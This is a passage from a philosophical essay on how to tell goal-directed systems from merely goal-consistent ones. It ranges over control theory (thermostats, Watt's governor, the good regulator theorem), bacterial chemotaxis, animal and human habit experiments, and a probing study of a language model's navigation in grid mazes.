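In reply, Bechtel argued in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that such systems still contain stand-ins for things outside them. The angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed, and the valve opens or closes accordingly. Bechtel seems to be right, because the speed affects the valve only through the arms. If rust held the arms half open, the valve would stay at the right setting for one particular speed however fast the engine was running, which is a recognisable kind of error.

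But the angle stands in for the engine's actual speed, as a measurement of it. The desired speed depends jointly on the weight of the arms, the lengths of the rods and the shape of the valve. A mechanic can change that speed by shortening a rod, but the governor does not compare the rod with anything. As with the proportional thermostat, one can write the governor's rule with several different reference speeds, but the governor has no separate part that makes one of them correct. If the engine runs too slowly for its owner, the unfulfilled goal is the owner's. If the whole linkage represents the desired speed, it is hard to see why the shape of a bowl wouldn't represent the place where a ball comes to rest.

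### The swimming bacterium

The bacterium *E. coli* contains a better regulator than Watt's. Receptors on its surface send a signal that makes it tumble. When it meets more of an attractant, such as a nutrient, the receptors become less active, so it tumbles less often. If the concentration then stays high, the receptors' activity returns to its old level. Biologists call this adaptation, and experiments have shown that the return is precise even when the amounts of the proteins involved change greatly. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues explained this precision by integral feedback, which uses a running total of errors and also lets a thermostat remove its last few degrees of error.

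One enzyme adds chemical tags to the receptors at a steady rate, and the tags make the receptors more active. Another enzyme removes tags, but only from active receptors. In a simple version of the model, let A be the activity, a the rate of adding tags, and b the rate of removing them for each unit of activity. Then

change in the number of tags = a − bA = b(a/b − A)

The number of tags is therefore a running total of the gap between A and a/b, and it stops changing only when A equals a/b. If a is 1 and b is 4, activity always returns to 0.25, however much attractant there is.

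So a/b, the ratio of two rates, is the loop's reference value, but no molecule stores it. If the cell made twice as much of the first enzyme, activity would return to 0.5 as precisely as it used to return to 0.25, and the cell would contain no unmet goal. The tags do stand for roughly the concentration the bacterium has recently been swimming through, and they can be out of date.

Swimming brings the bacterium to food, but it does not achieve steady receptor activity. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* treats perfect adaptation as a consequence of the way the bacterium detects change over time. The integral loop makes the receptors respond to how fast the concentration is changing, while smoothing out the quickest fluctuations. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, add that activity is sure to return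 to its resting level only if the input stays constant. A bacterium swimming toward food meets a rising input, which can keep receptor activity away from that level, so the loop may have a lasting error while the bacterium is getting closer to food. The bacterium has a feedback loop, a reference value and a short memory, and none of them represents the food it reaches.

### The good regulator theorem

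Two results from the mathematics of control might seem to show that such systems must contain representations after all. Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) begins with Gerd Sommerhoff's account of regulation, in which a response must suit the circumstances so that the outcome falls within a set of good ones. For example, a hunter hits a pheasant at whatever angle it flies past. For their proof, however, Conant and Ashby replace the set of good outcomes with a measure of how much the outcomes vary.

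Let S be the set of states of the system, with fixed probabilities, and R the set of the regulator's possible responses. Each pair of a state and a response leads to one outcome in a set Z. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. It is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more evenly spread. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's responses are a function of the system's states, h: S → R. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

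To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes. Shifting probability from one response to the other could make the outcomes less evenly distributed and so lower the entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. Therefore, all the responses that an optimal regulator gives to one state must lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator could use just one of them and do equally well.

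Suppose a heater has three settings, there are two kinds of weather, and the room reaches these temperatures:

| | High | Low | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold day** | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| **Mild day** | 25 | 20 | 15 |

A regulator that chooses "high" on cold days and "low" on mild ones always gives 20 degrees, while one that chooses "low" on cold days and "off" on mild ones always gives 15. The entropy is zero in both cases, so both regulators are optimal. (Conant and Ashby set such ties aside because they would complicate the proof.) But somebody who wanted 20 degrees would be satisfied only with the first, and the theorem's criterion for optimality doesn't take into account which temperature anybody wants.

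The good regulator theorem also shows less about models than its title suggests. *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that the function h is what machine-learning researchers call a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. It need not predict anything or even vary with the state. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) gives the example of a golfer on a green that slopes so that every putt ends up in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, and its angle is trivially a function of where the hole is, but it models nothing. Conant and Ashby accept that the theorem leaves out optimal regulators that are "unnecessarily complex". John Wentworth, quoted in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, calls their claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure.

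### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a sturdier result in 1976. It concerns linear systems with finitely many variables and unchanging laws, in which a separate process, the exosystem, generates the disturbance and the reference value. They assumed that

1. the closed loop is stable;
2. the controller brings the error to exactly zero in the long run;
3. it still does so after small changes in certain properties of the system, such as the strength of a heater.

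It follows that the controller must use feedback from the variable it regulates, and that the feedback path must contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics. (If there are several regulated variables, it needs several copies.)

The simplest case is a constant disturbance, such as a window that stays open. The exosystem's whole law is that the disturbance d stays the same:

next d = d

The thermostat with integral action adds half the error to its command u at each reading:

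next u = u + ½ × error

When the error is zero, this becomes next u = u, which is the same law. The room's temperature is u + d, so keeping it at 20 requires u = 20 − d. If the window lowers the temperature by 5 degrees, u settles at 25, and if it lowers it by 3, u settles at 23. While the error is zero, the stored command is therefore a copy of the disturbance with the sign reversed and 20 added.

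A purely proportional thermostat has no such memory. With its dial turned up to about 22.2 degrees, it holds the room at exactly 20 on an ordinary day. The third assumption matters because if the heater weakens with age to nine-tenths of its strength, the room drops to 19.8, whereas integral action brings it back to exactly 20.

The controller needs an internal copy suited to each kind of disturbance. Suppose the weather gets one degree colder between each reading and the next. The thermostat with integral action then settles at an error of 2 degrees, because it corrects by half the error each time, and that one degree only offsets the new cooling. To remove this error, it would need a second running total, for the rate at which the disturbance was changing. To cancel a daily cycle exactly, it would need an internal cycle with the same period.

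*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) drops the restriction to linear systems. It assumes that the system has finitely many states and, from any start, ends up in states that correspond to those of the exosystem, where the error is zero. It also assumes that, while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present one, and what the exosystem is doing can be inferred from the sequence of the controller's states. Under these assumptions, the controller's dynamics must be a faithful copy of the exosystem's.

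Thobani objects that too many things still count as a copy in this sense. The length of a bicycle's suspension spring tracks the height of the ground under the wheel, and under a suitable description the bicycle meets all of Wonham's conditions. But the spring tracks the ground only because the ground pushes on it, and nobody could use it to predict the next stretch of road. Even a rock on a beach can be described as a model of the waves, if it contains something that keeps time and the first wave determined where it came to rest. Thobani proposes that a real model must make predictions that something uses. The thermostat's stored command does rather better by this standard than the spring or the rock, because it lasts without a continuing error and the heater acts on it. It amounts to a minimal but useful model, which predicts that the disturbance will stay as it is.

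### Why a model of the world is not a goal

Even a perfect copy of the disturbance would not determine the goal. If the thermostat's stored command is 25, the owner may want 20 degrees while the window lowers the temperature by 5, or she may want 18 while it lowers the temperature by 7. Only the dial distinguishes the two cases.

The internal model principle also covers references that move. A telescope that follows a star needs a model of the sky's steady motion. That motion is the same whichever star the astronomer has chosen, so the model represents how the target moves but not which star is the target. Wonham quotes Mark Twain's account of learning to pilot a steamboat on the Mississippi, in which an older pilot tells him to steer by the shape of the river in his head. A pilot could use the same knowledge whether his destination was upstream or downstream.

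Some researchers use the good regulator theorem but drop the idea of purpose. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI systems that learn a compressed model of their surroundings in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, and suggest viewing intelligence as "embodied non-purposeful good regulation".

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, rescue the 1970 slogan by changing what "model" means. They consider an agent and an environment that affect each other step by step according to fixed rules. An observer chooses a good set G of joint states, each of which pairs a state x of the agent with a state y of the environment. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set of joint states, R, that the pair never leaves once it is in it. When the agent is in state x, the observer can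 then attribute to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that go with x in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Virgo and colleagues prove that the agent is a good regulator exactly when the beliefs attributed to it change consistently with the environment's rules and the agent's sensor readings, always imply that the joint state is good, and are possible for at least one state of the agent.

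A household thermostat might switch the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Suppose the room warms whenever the heater is on and cools whenever it is off, by at most half a degree between readings. Once the room is in its usual range, the observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is between 18.5 and 21 degrees when the heater is on, and between 19 and 21.5 when it is off. If the good set is 18 to 22 degrees, the thermostat is a good regulator.

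This theorem needs none of the special assumptions of the older ones because it requires very little of a model. Even a doorstop has a model in this sense. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial, since a doorstop has only one state and its attributed belief never changes. They compare it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with every clue. They also insist that the model and the good set belong to the observer as much as to the agent. The thermostat would be just as good a regulator if the observer had chosen a good set of 10 to 30 degrees. So the theorem cannot show that the goal is inside the agent, because the observer must supply a goal before the theorem applies.

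### What an inner goal explains

The better argument for goal representations is that some behaviour is very hard to explain without them. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 a mathematician proved that nobody could. Because the construction they sought was impossible, their work was not converging on it and they could not have been receiving signals from it. Yet they were plainly trying to do something specific, and we can explain what it was by saying that they had a representation of the square they wanted to construct.

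A set point can, to a limited extent, distinguish goals that produce the same behaviour. If a heater can warm a room only to 30 degrees, it will run at full power whether the dial is set to 50 or 60, so the two unreachable goals differ only in the dial setting.

In *GOALIATH*, the psychologist Hommel (2021) asks what is the least that could count as a goal representation. He is wary of explaining behaviour by goals that observers have read into it, since very simple machines can appear to chase or flee. He nevertheless thinks that three kinds of evidence justify keeping the concept. First, people prepare for the outcome of a movement before they make it. For example, brain areas that respond to faces become active before a movement that brings up a picture of a face. Second, people react to mistakes, often pressing the right key straight after the wrong one and then slowing down on the next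 trial. Third, people do different things in the same surroundings, such as eating when they are hungry and not when they are full. These findings lead him to a working definition of a goal as whatever lets an agent represent aspects of an outcome beforehand, be sensitive to how far the actual outcome differs from the expected one, and behave differently in the same situation.

A thermostat arguably meets even this definition. Its dial represents a temperature before the room reaches it, its error measures the difference between the two, and the setting determines whether it heats a room at 19 degrees. Watt's governor contains nothing that represents the desired speed in advance. The bacterium can behave differently at the same concentration, depending on where it has just been, but nothing in it represents food beforehand. Hommel's definition also requires some use of feedback, but not during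 the movement, so someone who throws paper at a bin satisfies it if she would notice a miss.

Hommel's theory does more to explain how people find new ways to reach a familiar goal. When someone makes a movement, the brain stores the motor pattern together with its perceived effects in what Hommel calls an event file. A goal is a set of criteria for selecting among these files. If someone wants to grasp a cup quickly and with little effort, the file for her right hand matches best. If she only wants to grasp something, the files for her right hand, her left hand and even her foot match equally well, so she is more likely to vary what she does. The criteria specify effects rather than movements, so the same criteria can select a different movement when the usual one is no longer suitable.

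Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, emphasise that goals also combine with one another and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury can form the goal of running it without getting injured, and will then lengthen her practice runs more gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she can add stretching to her routine without having been rewarded for it.

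Abel and Ho use the example of a rat to show that combining goals has a different effect from combining behaviours. A big cheese lies straight ahead of the rat, with a small blue cheese off to the left of the path and a small pink one off to the right. A rat that wants the big cheese and the blue one bends its route to the left, while a rat that wants the big cheese and the pink one bends it to the right. Averaging these two routes gives a straight line, which misses both small cheeses. A rat that combines the goals will visit all three. A system that stored only successful routes would have nothing suitable to combine.

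How a system represents its goals also limits which goals it can have. In reinforcement learning, the goal is usually represented as a numerical reward that the system tries to accumulate. Abel and Ho describe a proof that some ways of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation. Suppose a machine is meant to pick matching socks, first a left one and then a right one, each red or blue, but keeps no record of its first choice. Let the rewards be a for a red left sock, b for a blue left one, c for a red right one and d for a blue right one. The matching pairs score a + c and b + d, and the odd pairs score a + d and b + c. Each set totals a + b + c + d, so the two matching pairs cannot both score higher than the two odd ones. The machine would need a reward that took account of its first choice.

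A badly chosen subgoal can also lead a system away from the goal it is meant to serve. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. If slowing down carries no penalty, she can collect the most rewards by repeatedly slowing down and then improving. Abel and Ho point out that she also has to penalise herself for getting slower.

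By these standards, the thermostat's set point is a very poor goal representation. It cannot combine with other goals, and nothing the thermostat could learn would lead it to close the window. But the argument shows only that systems that can do these things need inner goals, and not every goal-directed system has to do them. The bacterium reaches food without an inner goal, and whether it has a goal at all depends on whether reaching the same end by varied means is enough.

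### Outcome-directed and goal-directed systems

The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes outcome-directed from goal-directed systems in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025) and a 2026 summary of its argument. A system is outcome-directed if its pattern of behaviour shows that it brings about certain outcomes. It is goal-directed if it has real inner representations of goals and uses them to work out what to do. The bacterium is outcome-directed, while the person planning a marathon is both.

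Shea argues that people who define agency by inner representations have overlooked coherence, which the behavioural approach guarantees. Under Dennett's intentional stance, an observer can attribute goals to a system only if its behaviour is fairly coherent, since otherwise the goals would be no use for predicting what it does. A system with inner representations need not be coherent, because it might represent each of several goals perfectly well and still pursue them in ways that defeat one another.

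Suppose somebody installs a proportional heater set to 22 degrees and a proportional air conditioner set to 18 in the same room, each with a gain of 9. With no outside disturbance, the temperature y is

y = 9(22 − y) − 9(y − 18)
19y = 360
y ≈ 18.9

The heater supplies about 27.5 degrees of warmth, and the air conditioner removes about 8.5 of them. If an open window removes another 5 degrees, the room cools by only about a quarter of a degree. The room stays at about 19 degrees, but no part of the machinery represents that temperature, and the room reaches neither of the two set points the machinery does contain. An observer who looked only at the temperature would conclude that a single, efficient system was aiming at about 19.

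Shea's example is that people have the same difficulty with food and social status. Someone at a buffet may hold back because his friends would think less of him if he gorged himself. If he weighed the two goals differently from one minute to the next, he might embarrass himself and still go home hungry, even if he was always good at finding the best way to each goal. So Shea thinks an agent needs mechanisms that trade off its goals in a fairly stable way. He treats this coherence as a matter of degree and deliberately defines it loosely. A system needs more of it as its ways of choosing and controlling behaviour become more complex, because one output can then undermine another in more ways. Engineers who want an AI system to be an agent, not just a tool, would therefore have to build or train it to keep its goals consistent as well as pursue them.

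Hommel's work raises a doubt about how much coherence to require. He argues that people's actions are compromises between criteria that may be unrelated or even contradictory, such as hunger, curiosity and an experimenter's instructions, rather than the execution of one settled goal. These criteria keep competing after movement starts. For example, when a hand reaches for one place, the other places it could have gone to still influence its path. Shea can accept this, since he says that substantial incoherence is normal in people, and a competition that ends in the best overall match is itself a way of trading off goals. The room with the heater and the air conditioner has no such mechanism. Each machine has a goal in the minimal sense, but together they do not form an agent with the goal of keeping the room at 19 degrees.

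## How to tell goal-directed from merely goal-consistent behaviour

An observer can't tell from a steady temperature alone whether a room has a thermostat, or whether anything in the room is set to that temperature. Any behaviour has many results, and watching it doesn't show which of them the system would have acted to protect. The observer has to interfere with the system to find out, and different ways of interfering can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour.

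### Disturbing a suspected variable

Powers proposed a procedure now known as the test for the controlled variable. According to *To Mix or Not To Mix*, the tester guesses at a variable the system might be controlling, disturbs it and watches whether the system removes the effect. If the system doesn't, the tester guesses again. The tester needs to compare how far the variable moved with how far it would have moved if nothing had compensated.

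Powers demonstrates this with two rubber bands joined by a knot. A demonstrator puts a pen through one end and a volunteer puts a pen through the other, and both draw on a whiteboard with a small dot in the middle. The demonstrator has privately asked the volunteer to keep the knot over the dot.

To simplify, suppose the knot is always midway between the pens. If v and d are the positions of the volunteer's and demonstrator's pens, in centimetres to the right of the dot, then

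knot = (v + d)/2

The pens start at −15 and 15 centimetres, so the knot is over the dot. The demonstrator moves his pen 10 centimetres to the right, to 25. If the volunteer kept still, the knot would shift by 5 centimetres. Instead she moves her pen to −24, and the knot shifts by only half a centimetre, a tenth of the shift expected without compensation.

The same movement also tests other guesses, such as that the volunteer is trying to keep the stretch of the bands constant. The pens were 30 centimetres apart, and the demonstrator's movement alone would have made the gap 40. The gap is now 49. The volunteer has nearly doubled the change instead of opposing it, so she can't be controlling the gap.

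It is harder to rule out that the volunteer is mirroring the demonstrator's pen, because keeping the knot over the dot requires almost the same movements. Moving his pen therefore can't show which goal she has, but pulling the knot aside with a hook could. If she were controlling the knot, she would move her pen to bring it back, but if she were mirroring his pen, she would not, because his pen hadn't moved.

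The tester has to know enough physics to predict what would have happened without compensation. An open window cools both the room with the proportional thermostat and the thick-walled room with the stuck heater by half a degree. The drop would have been larger without the heater's response only in the first room, so the tester can tell the rooms apart if they know how much heat the walls let through.

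The ball in the bowl is harder to classify. If the slope is part of the ball's surroundings, the tester should expect the ball to return, and nothing has compensated. If the slope counts as the thing that compensates, the ball passes the test. Nagel's independence requirement left much the same choice unsettled. A tester can add a further step and block the system's measurements. If someone hides the knot from the volunteer, the knot will presumably drift away from the dot, but the ball makes no measurements that a tester could block.

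The test can also miss a goal. Frankfurt's coasting driver does nothing if a slope changes his speed from 50 to 55 kilometres an hour, because he is happy with either. A tester who stopped there would conclude that he wasn't controlling his speed. The test would also miss Ana's aim if somebody disturbed her ball of paper in mid-air.

A system can also pass the test without any action by a person, so the test detects control but doesn't settle Frankfurt's question about whose guidance it is. Marken explains the knee jerk as control of a muscle's length. The doctor's tap stretches the muscle at the front of the thigh, and the kick shortens it again. If Marken is right, the muscle's length is a controlled variable even though the patient hasn't done anything.

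### What people see in the rubber bands

People are bad at identifying the volunteer's goal when they can only watch. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed a 32-second video of the demonstration to about 102 visitors at university open days and asked what the volunteer had been told to do. None got it right. Some thought the volunteer was drawing a horse, a map of Crete or two boxing kangaroos, and others thought the volunteer was copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite. After reading the correct answer and watching again, most found that answer believable.

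In an online version whose instructions mentioned the knot in the rubber band, 13 per cent of 203 people new to the demonstration gave the right answer. In a third study, the researchers told 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five in the first group and four in the second got the answer right, so directing attention to the knot made no real difference.

It makes sense that looking at the knot would not be enough. A well-controlled variable hardly changes, and a still knot may just look like one that nobody is pulling very hard. To see that someone is keeping it still, the viewer has to work out where it would otherwise have gone. But the people told to watch the knot reported watching it only about half the time. On a scale from 0 (none of the time) to 10 (all of the time), they rated their attention to the knot at 4.8 on average, and to the pen at 4.3. The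 result is therefore weaker evidence about careful watching than it might seem.

Willett and colleagues also built a computer model of the volunteer. Its only input was the path of the demonstrator's pen, measured from the video. Two control loops, one for horizontal position and one for vertical, compared the knot's position with a reference value and moved the model's pen to reduce the error. The researchers adjusted each loop's gain, speed of response and reference value to fit the video. The model's pen movements then had a correlation of 0.98 with the volunteer's, and the model drew almost exactly the same "kangaroos". Nothing in the model represented a kangaroo, so the drawing could be a side effect of controlling the knot.

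The model also helped to separate two nearly identical goals. With the reference values set exactly at the dot, the typical error was 7 per cent of the range of the volunteer's movements, but a reference position slightly to the left reduced it to 3 per cent. The researchers inferred that the volunteer saw the board at an angle and was keeping the knot where it *looked* as if it was over the dot. (In the video, then, the knot was slightly to one side of the dot, which can't have helped the viewers.)

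A good fit doesn't prove that the knot was the goal. The model's pen path is almost a mirror image of the demonstrator's, so a model that simply mirrored his pen would probably fit about as well. The main reason to believe that the volunteer was controlling the knot is that the demonstrator had asked for it. The model shows that the volunteer could produce both the drawing and the mirroring without aiming at either, but only a different disturbance, such as pulling the knot aside, would show which goal the volunteer had.

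### Making the outcome worthless

Disturbing the knot shows what the volunteer is correcting, but not whether she would stop if she no longer had a reason to do it. Psychologists who study animal learning test this through outcome devaluation, in which they make the outcome of an action worthless and see whether the animal still performs the action.

In the original experiments, hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether or not they pressed (Adams and Dickinson, 1981, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*). The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. They did this by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous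 Instrumental Chain*). When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got any food for it, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

The lever had to deliver no food during this last stage, because otherwise the rats could have learned on the spot that pressing now produced something nasty. Instead, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now disgusting. The comparison with the other rats shows that it wasn't illness alone that made them press less. So the experiments are good evidence that an inner state representing the food helped to produce the pressing.

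De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that after moderate training, rats usually press a lever less once the food it delivers has been devalued, but after extensive training they keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists call this a habit. The sight of the lever or the box now triggers the response directly, regardless of the food's value.

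A second procedure, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome as attractive as before but weakens or reverses its connection with the action. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use the standard measure of this connection:

ΔP = P(outcome if one acts) − P(outcome if one does not)

In their experiments, students could press a key once a second to win coins. During training, pressing had a 60 per cent chance of a reward and not pressing had no chance, so ΔP was 0.6. During the test, pressing still had a 60 per cent chance, but not pressing had a 90 per cent chance, so ΔP was −0.3. In a two-minute block of the test, someone who kept pressing every second out of habit would win about 72 times, while someone who never pressed would win about 108 times.

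### The missing human habits

Psychologists have struggled to produce the rats' habits in people. De Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts. In one, people pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to either wrist, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. In another, people trained for either one day (about 2,100 key presses on average) or three days (about 11,400) to earn chocolates and popcorn, then ate one of the two snacks until they wanted no more. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had eaten, and the extra training made no difference.

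Molinero and colleagues, who used contingency degradation, also failed to find an effect of extra training. In their first experiment, 50 students had four times as much training with one symbol as with another. When pressing became counterproductive, the average rate fell from 0.88 to 0.36 presses a second for the less familiar symbol and from 0.90 to 0.38 for the more familiar one. They found no effect of extra training in two further experiments either.

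Molinero's group describe experiments in which people made habitual errors when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare a response, but not when they had longer. This suggests that people do form habits but can override them when they have time. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports more habitual responding after longer training with a mobile game, so laboratory settings may also be part of the reason habits are hard to detect in people.

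People who keep responding after devaluation may be pursuing a goal. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that someone full of chocolate might keep earning it to eat later, or because pressing keys is less boring than doing nothing. They replaced snacks with money, so that the devalued outcome cost people money. Training again had no effect, and far fewer people seemed habitual than in earlier studies that used food. Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about devaluation.

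Balleine and Dickinson found in several experiments that a single illness reduced rats' lever pressing for sugar only if the rats had tasted the sugar again afterwards. Until then, a rat might press because it had not yet discovered that it disliked the sugar. In their 2005 experiments, Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one illness, the rats performed the second action less but not the first, so in the same test they seemed to care about the outcome for only one of the actions. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action too. The experimenters think that actions close to the food depend partly on learned reactions to signals of food, while earlier actions depend on the food's value as the rat has experienced it. If so, a drop in responding isn't always evidence that the rat is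 working out what its action leads to.

De Wit's group raise a more general problem, which is that the devaluation test can't distinguish a strong habit from weak control by goals. Either could make someone keep responding after devaluation.

### When the tests disagree

Suppose a woman's office has moved across town, and one morning she drives to the old building out of habit. When wind pushes her car sideways, she steers it back, so a tester who disturbed the car's position would find that she controls it very well. But the drive no longer gets her to work, and she might have gone to the old building even if somebody had reminded her of the move at breakfast. She uses feedback to carry out the habit, although the habit itself doesn't change when the trip stops being useful.

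*Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats were sensitive to feedback from an outcome but not to what they had already learned about its value. A signal indicated which of two levers to press for sugar pellets. The experimenters then made some of the rats averse to the pellets. These rats still chose the correct lever, and in a test without food they pressed it as much as the others did. When the levers delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less.

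A habit in this sense differs from an automatic action. Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, describes rats that practised a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days. By an overall measure, both groups still took the reward's value into account when performing it. A fluent action may therefore still depend on its goal.

The two tests can also give the opposite results. Ana's throw fails the disturbance test, but it passes the devaluation test because she won't throw her paper at the bin if somebody tells her it is now for glass only.

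Devaluation and contingency degradation tests can give different results. According to Molinero's group, damage to hippocampal structures can make rats insensitive to a change in contingency while leaving them sensitive to devaluation. A thermostat shows how this might happen in a simpler system. It passes a crude version of the devaluation test, since it stops heating if its owner turns the dial down. But if its heater were replaced with a cooling unit, it would run the unit harder as the room got colder. Its set point affects what it does, but it has no way to detect whether its commands still move the temperature towards that point.

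All of the tests are worth keeping despite these disagreements. A cybernetician can count the driver's lane-keeping as purposeful whether or not the trip serves a purpose. A causal theorist will want to know whether a present intention or desire explains the trip, and devaluation gives better evidence about that than a disturbance test does. Devaluation also comes closer to detecting what Shea means by a goal-directed system, as opposed to an outcome-directed one.

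### Looking inside a language model

Experimenters have to infer a rat's representation of food from when it presses a lever, but they can record an artificial neural network's internal activity directly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined such recordings with changes to the network's surroundings. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids of open squares and walls towards a goal square. The model received the full grid as text and chose one step at a time.

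The researchers made ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each grid. The share of optimal moves fell from about 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent without walls to two-thirds in the densest mazes. This steady decline looks more like a sign of limited ability than of a missing goal.

Reflecting or rotating the grids, flipping them about a diagonal, or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference to performance. The swap is particularly informative because a model that was merely biased toward one direction would have set off the wrong way. The results are good evidence of plasticity, the behavioural view's criterion, at least within this kind of task.

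The researchers also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. It is hard to tell from these moves whether the model had a second goal or treated the key as a step towards its original goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

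Probes are small classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and its best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned about the grid and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It was better at predicting five or more moves in a row before the reasoning, but even then it got the first five right only 7 per cent of the time (chance would be about 0.1 per cent). The model's activity seems to contain a rough plan, with more detail about the next step once the model has reasoned.

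The researchers then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own inaccurate picture of the grid. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map the probe decoded. This might mean that the model was heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. But the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did: about 87 per cent of moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. So the probe's map often contained errors that the model didn't make. Some wrong moves would also look right on an inaccurate map by luck, since two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid.

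A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a run in which the goal or the model's own position was different. Replacing it at any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing it at every layer did change the move, but when the researchers replaced the activity for the text of the grid, this was close to giving the model the other grid. The experiments don't show which inner states help produce the moves.

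Even a perfect probe for the goal's position wouldn't show that the model is aiming for it. The same probe also detects walls, and nobody thinks the model is aiming for those. As with the telescope that follows a star, representing the surroundings doesn't determine what the goal is. The best evidence that the model treats the square as a goal is that its moves change when the square moves. The probes then help explain how it might do this.

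### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behavioural tests nor probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say these methods show only how well a system fits the framework someone uses to describe it.

Under one definition they criticise, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing that goal. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, because none leads to any, so a mouse that is looking for cheese may be impossible to tell from one that is wandering about. If the maze instead contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is again equally good, because they all end in the same place.

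These cases are a problem for someone who can only watch, but an experimenter can change the maze. She can put cheese in one corner, move it, block the shortest route and see what the mouse does. She can also replace the black hole with a weaker one that the mouse could escape. If the mouse neither resists the pull nor makes up for anything that slows its fall, there is no sign that it is trying to reach the hole. This is Sommerhoff's point that a response counts as directed at an outcome only if it makes a difference to whether the outcome occurs.

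Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, protein or relief from hunger, and it may want it now or later. An experimenter can separate some of these possibilities by feeding the mouse first or offering it a different cheese. But each result leaves finer distinctions to test, and some of the mouse's possible goals, like some of the torpedo's, are always met together.

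I would not conclude from this that the goal depends on the observer. In the rubber-band experiment, the experimenter decides which variable to disturb, but she doesn't decide whether the volunteer will compensate. If two experimenters make the same guess about the goal and agree about what would happen without compensation, they should get the same result. Nobody can measure a table's length with infinite precision either, but its length isn't a matter of opinion. There may also be no fact about whether the mouse wants cheese in general or this particular piece, in which case the less specific description would be the accurate one.

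A disturbance test still requires the tester to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings, as the ball in the bowl shows. And objective evidence of control is evidence of a goal only if having a goal consists in controlling something, and the four views disagree about that. To that extent, Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measurement depends on the framework behind it.

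They also doubt that a goal has to be fully inside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. An experimenter who offered it yellow wax and white cheese would probably conclude that it was after yellow things, while someone who considered why it had learned this would say it was after cheese. More such experiments would not settle which of these is the mouse's goal.

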